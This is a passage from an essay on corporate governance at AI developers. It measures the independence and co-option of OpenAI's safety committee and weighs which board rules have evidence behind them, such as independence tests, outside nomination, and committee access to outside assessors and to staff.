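| Anthropic | Yes | A trust whose members own no shares and can elect most of the directors |
| Google | Yes | Two founders with about half the votes in its parent company |
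| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, who has most of the votes |
| xAI | Yes | Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive |
| Microsoft | No | Many separate shareholders |

At Meta and xAI, a safety committee would oversee the person who decides whether its members keep their seats. Bebchuk and Hamdani's objection to ordinary independent directors therefore applies in full, whatever test of independence the company adopts.

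### Measuring independence and co-option at OpenAI

All four people who sat on OpenAI's committee in late 2025 were still directors when Christiano joined. If they all still serve on the committee, it has five members:

| Member | Joined the board | Reported business or career tie to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major customer |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | None |
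| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | None |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | None |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021 |

Formal independence depends on which exchange's test we use. Christiano would pass the employment rule on either exchange because he left OpenAI more than three years ago. D'Angelo's result could differ between the two. Suppose Quora has revenue of $100 million and pays OpenAI $5 million a year. The NYSE's limit would be 2% of Quora's revenue, or $2 million, so he would fail. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue, and OpenAI, the recipient, has revenue of many billions of dollars, so he would easily pass. The committee's independence ratio would therefore be 4/5 under the NYSE's test and 5/5 under Nasdaq's.

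Four of the five members joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019, so co-option is 4/5, or 0.8, compared with an average of 0.47 for whole boards in Coles and colleagues' sample. D'Angelo, the only member who joined earlier, also has the clearest business tie. Non-co-opted independence is 1/5 if he counts as independent and zero if he doesn't. Weighting by tenure lowers co-option to about 0.47, because D'Angelo has served longer than the other four combined.

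A co-option of 0.8 looks bad, but the figure could easily be misleading. Seligman counts as co-opted because she joined in March 2024, in the same round of appointments that put Altman back on the board. D'Angelo and the two directors who had arrived after the crisis chose her, so Altman had no vote, though he may have had some influence. D'Angelo counts as not co-opted, although Altman was already a director when D'Angelo joined in 2018. Counting the members who joined while Altman had a vote on the board also gives four out of five, but with D'Angelo in place of Seligman.

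Neither count shows who proposed the other three. Altman might have suggested them or reluctantly accepted them because regulators and employees wanted stronger oversight.

The members' actions don't match their classification very well either. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman despite his business tie. Christiano is a former employee who joined under Altman, but he doesn't sound like a loyalist. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A statement on joining is weaker evidence than a vote, and he may find it harder to object once he has worked with the other directors for a few years.

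The nonprofit's whole board shows a wider gap between formal status and actual ties. Before Christiano joined, it had ten members. Only Altman was an employee or manager, so the other nine would pass a test based only on employment. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Some of these ties are looser than others (one director's firm is a partner in an AI data-center fund), and the group is looking for conflicts. But even if it is wrong about two of the six, the share of directors without ties would be 60%, compared with the 90% who would pass the employment test.

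### Does research on ordinary boards apply?

The reasons an ordinary director might go easy on a chief executive mostly apply at AI developers too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, can vote when the board of its nonprofit fills a seat. AI researchers, executives and investors often know each other from earlier jobs. The committee also depends on the company for information, because outsiders can test a released model but usually can't see how an unreleased one behaves in training.

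This last problem is probably worse at AI developers than at most of the companies studied. Duchin and colleagues found that new independent directors worsened performance at companies that outsiders found hard to understand. A developer that keeps its model designs secret is presumably hard for outsiders to understand, so replacing knowledgeable directors with outsiders could do harm.

Few of the outcomes that researchers measured concern safety, which makes them less relevant here. Studies of misconduct and fines are more relevant, but they count violations of existing rules, and a new AI model may cause harm that those rules don't cover. The banking crisis is perhaps the best comparison, because the losses were sudden and large and fell partly on outsiders. The evidence from that crisis supports powerful risk officers more clearly than it supports independent directors.

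There are also too few AI developers to test any of this directly. Suppose a developer with a weak safety committee has a 30% chance of a serious incident each year, and one with a strong committee has a 15% chance. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 120 company-years of data on each kind of developer, which would take 40 years to collect with three developers of each kind.

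The objection to strict tests that I would take most seriously is the shortage of experts without ties.

Christiano, for example, spent years at OpenAI, has worked on testing AI models for the US government, and was one of the first trustees of the trust that elects Anthropic's directors. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. METR is now a separate nonprofit that assesses OpenAI's models. A rule against all such ties would exclude him and many of the other people who could spot a flaw in a safety test.

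The earlier rule that a director makes an inquiry when $pV > c + k$ shows how this could prevent useful inquiries. Suppose finding a flaw is worth 15 ($V$) and an inquiry takes effort worth 1 ($c$). An expert with friends at the company has a 20% chance of finding a flaw ($p$), and her loyalty to them adds 1.5 ($k$) to the burden of inquiring. Her expected benefit is 3, which exceeds the total burden of 2.5, so she inquires. A stranger with no expertise has no such loyalty, but she has only a 5% chance of finding a flaw. Her expected benefit is 0.75, which is less than the effort of 1, so she doesn't inquire.

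Expertise doesn't always help, though. It seemed to offset the effects of co-option on audit committees, but at banks it was associated with weaker risk management, perhaps because experts share their industry's view of which risks are normal.

### Which rules have evidence behind them

A fixed test of independence is worth having as a minimum. The evidence for it is correlational and comes from other industries, but companies with independent audit committees have less misconduct, and the test is easy to apply. It would have kept Altman off OpenAI's first safety committee. The payment limit should be based on the revenue of the director's other company, as the NYSE's is, because almost no customer pays a large developer enough to exceed a limit based on the developer's revenue, however much the customer depends on the developer. Passing the test shouldn't create a presumption of independence,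 although it now does in Delaware.

The evidence for rules about appointment dates is more specific, since studies link co-option to misstated accounts and higher fines. But co-option is hard to separate from the chief executive's tenure, and the measure is of little use at companies whose founders still run them. Zuckerberg has been Meta's chief executive from the start, so a ban on co-opted directors would disqualify every director. Developers could instead publish who first proposed each committee member. Ferri and colleagues' findings suggest this is informative, although they measured shareholders' votes, not safety.

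Chinese directors' votes and US studies of pay and acquisitions provide good evidence that personal ties matter. We expect the same in decisions about AI safety only by analogy. Because experts without ties are scarce, reviewing ties case by case makes more sense than banning them, with members stepping aside from decisions where a tie is strong. Someone outside the board should do the review. Disclosure alone isn't enough, since in Rose and colleagues' experiment it made directors more lenient toward a friend.

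OpenAI already accepts part of this idea for the outside organizations that assess its models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for those organizations. It would be odd to hold the directors who can stop a release to a lower standard.

The case for outside nomination rests mostly on analogy, and even at ordinary companies there is little evidence about its results. Investors may profit from a risky release, so someone else would need to nominate a safety committee's members. Delaware's attorney general is one candidate, since she legally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are all of humanity. She gets advance notice of significant governance changes but has no vote on directors. A veto over committee members would give her more influence, but attorneys general have political aims of their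 own. OpenAI might also tell a committee less if its members owed their seats to an official who could sue the company.

Protection against removal may matter as much as nomination, since three of the four directors who dismissed Altman soon left the board. At Meta, under a 2019 order from the US Federal Trade Commission, an independent nominating committee chooses the members of the board's privacy committee, and only a supermajority of the board can remove them. This shows that a company with a controlling founder can have such a rule, but not that the rule works.

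The evidence best supports giving a safety committee a defined remit and direct access to staff and test results. It comes from research on audit committees, which hear directly from outside auditors, and on banks with powerful risk officers. A remit without power or information probably does little. The weak point in the analogy with auditing is that auditors have agreed accounting standards, while the White House accord sets no single method for testing AI models.

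OpenAI's committee has strong formal powers but perhaps not enough information. Its chair is entitled to the same information as the company's directors, but that information comes largely from management. The nonprofit can also ask the company for staff, research and access to models, and the nonprofit's board ultimately decides what it reasonably needs. However, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety".

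Outside assessors could supply some of the missing information. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Many researchers think the program falls far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

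Those limits apply to what the public sees. If the assessors also reported to the safety committee, as outside auditors would under the accord, committee members could read the full findings without any trade secrets becoming public.

The committee also needs to hear from employees. In the months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom said the company had accused him of dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information and denies firing them for raising concerns, but they dispute its account. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they say and to whom. If committee members could question staff without managers present, employees would have an approved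 way to raise a concern with someone who can halt a release.
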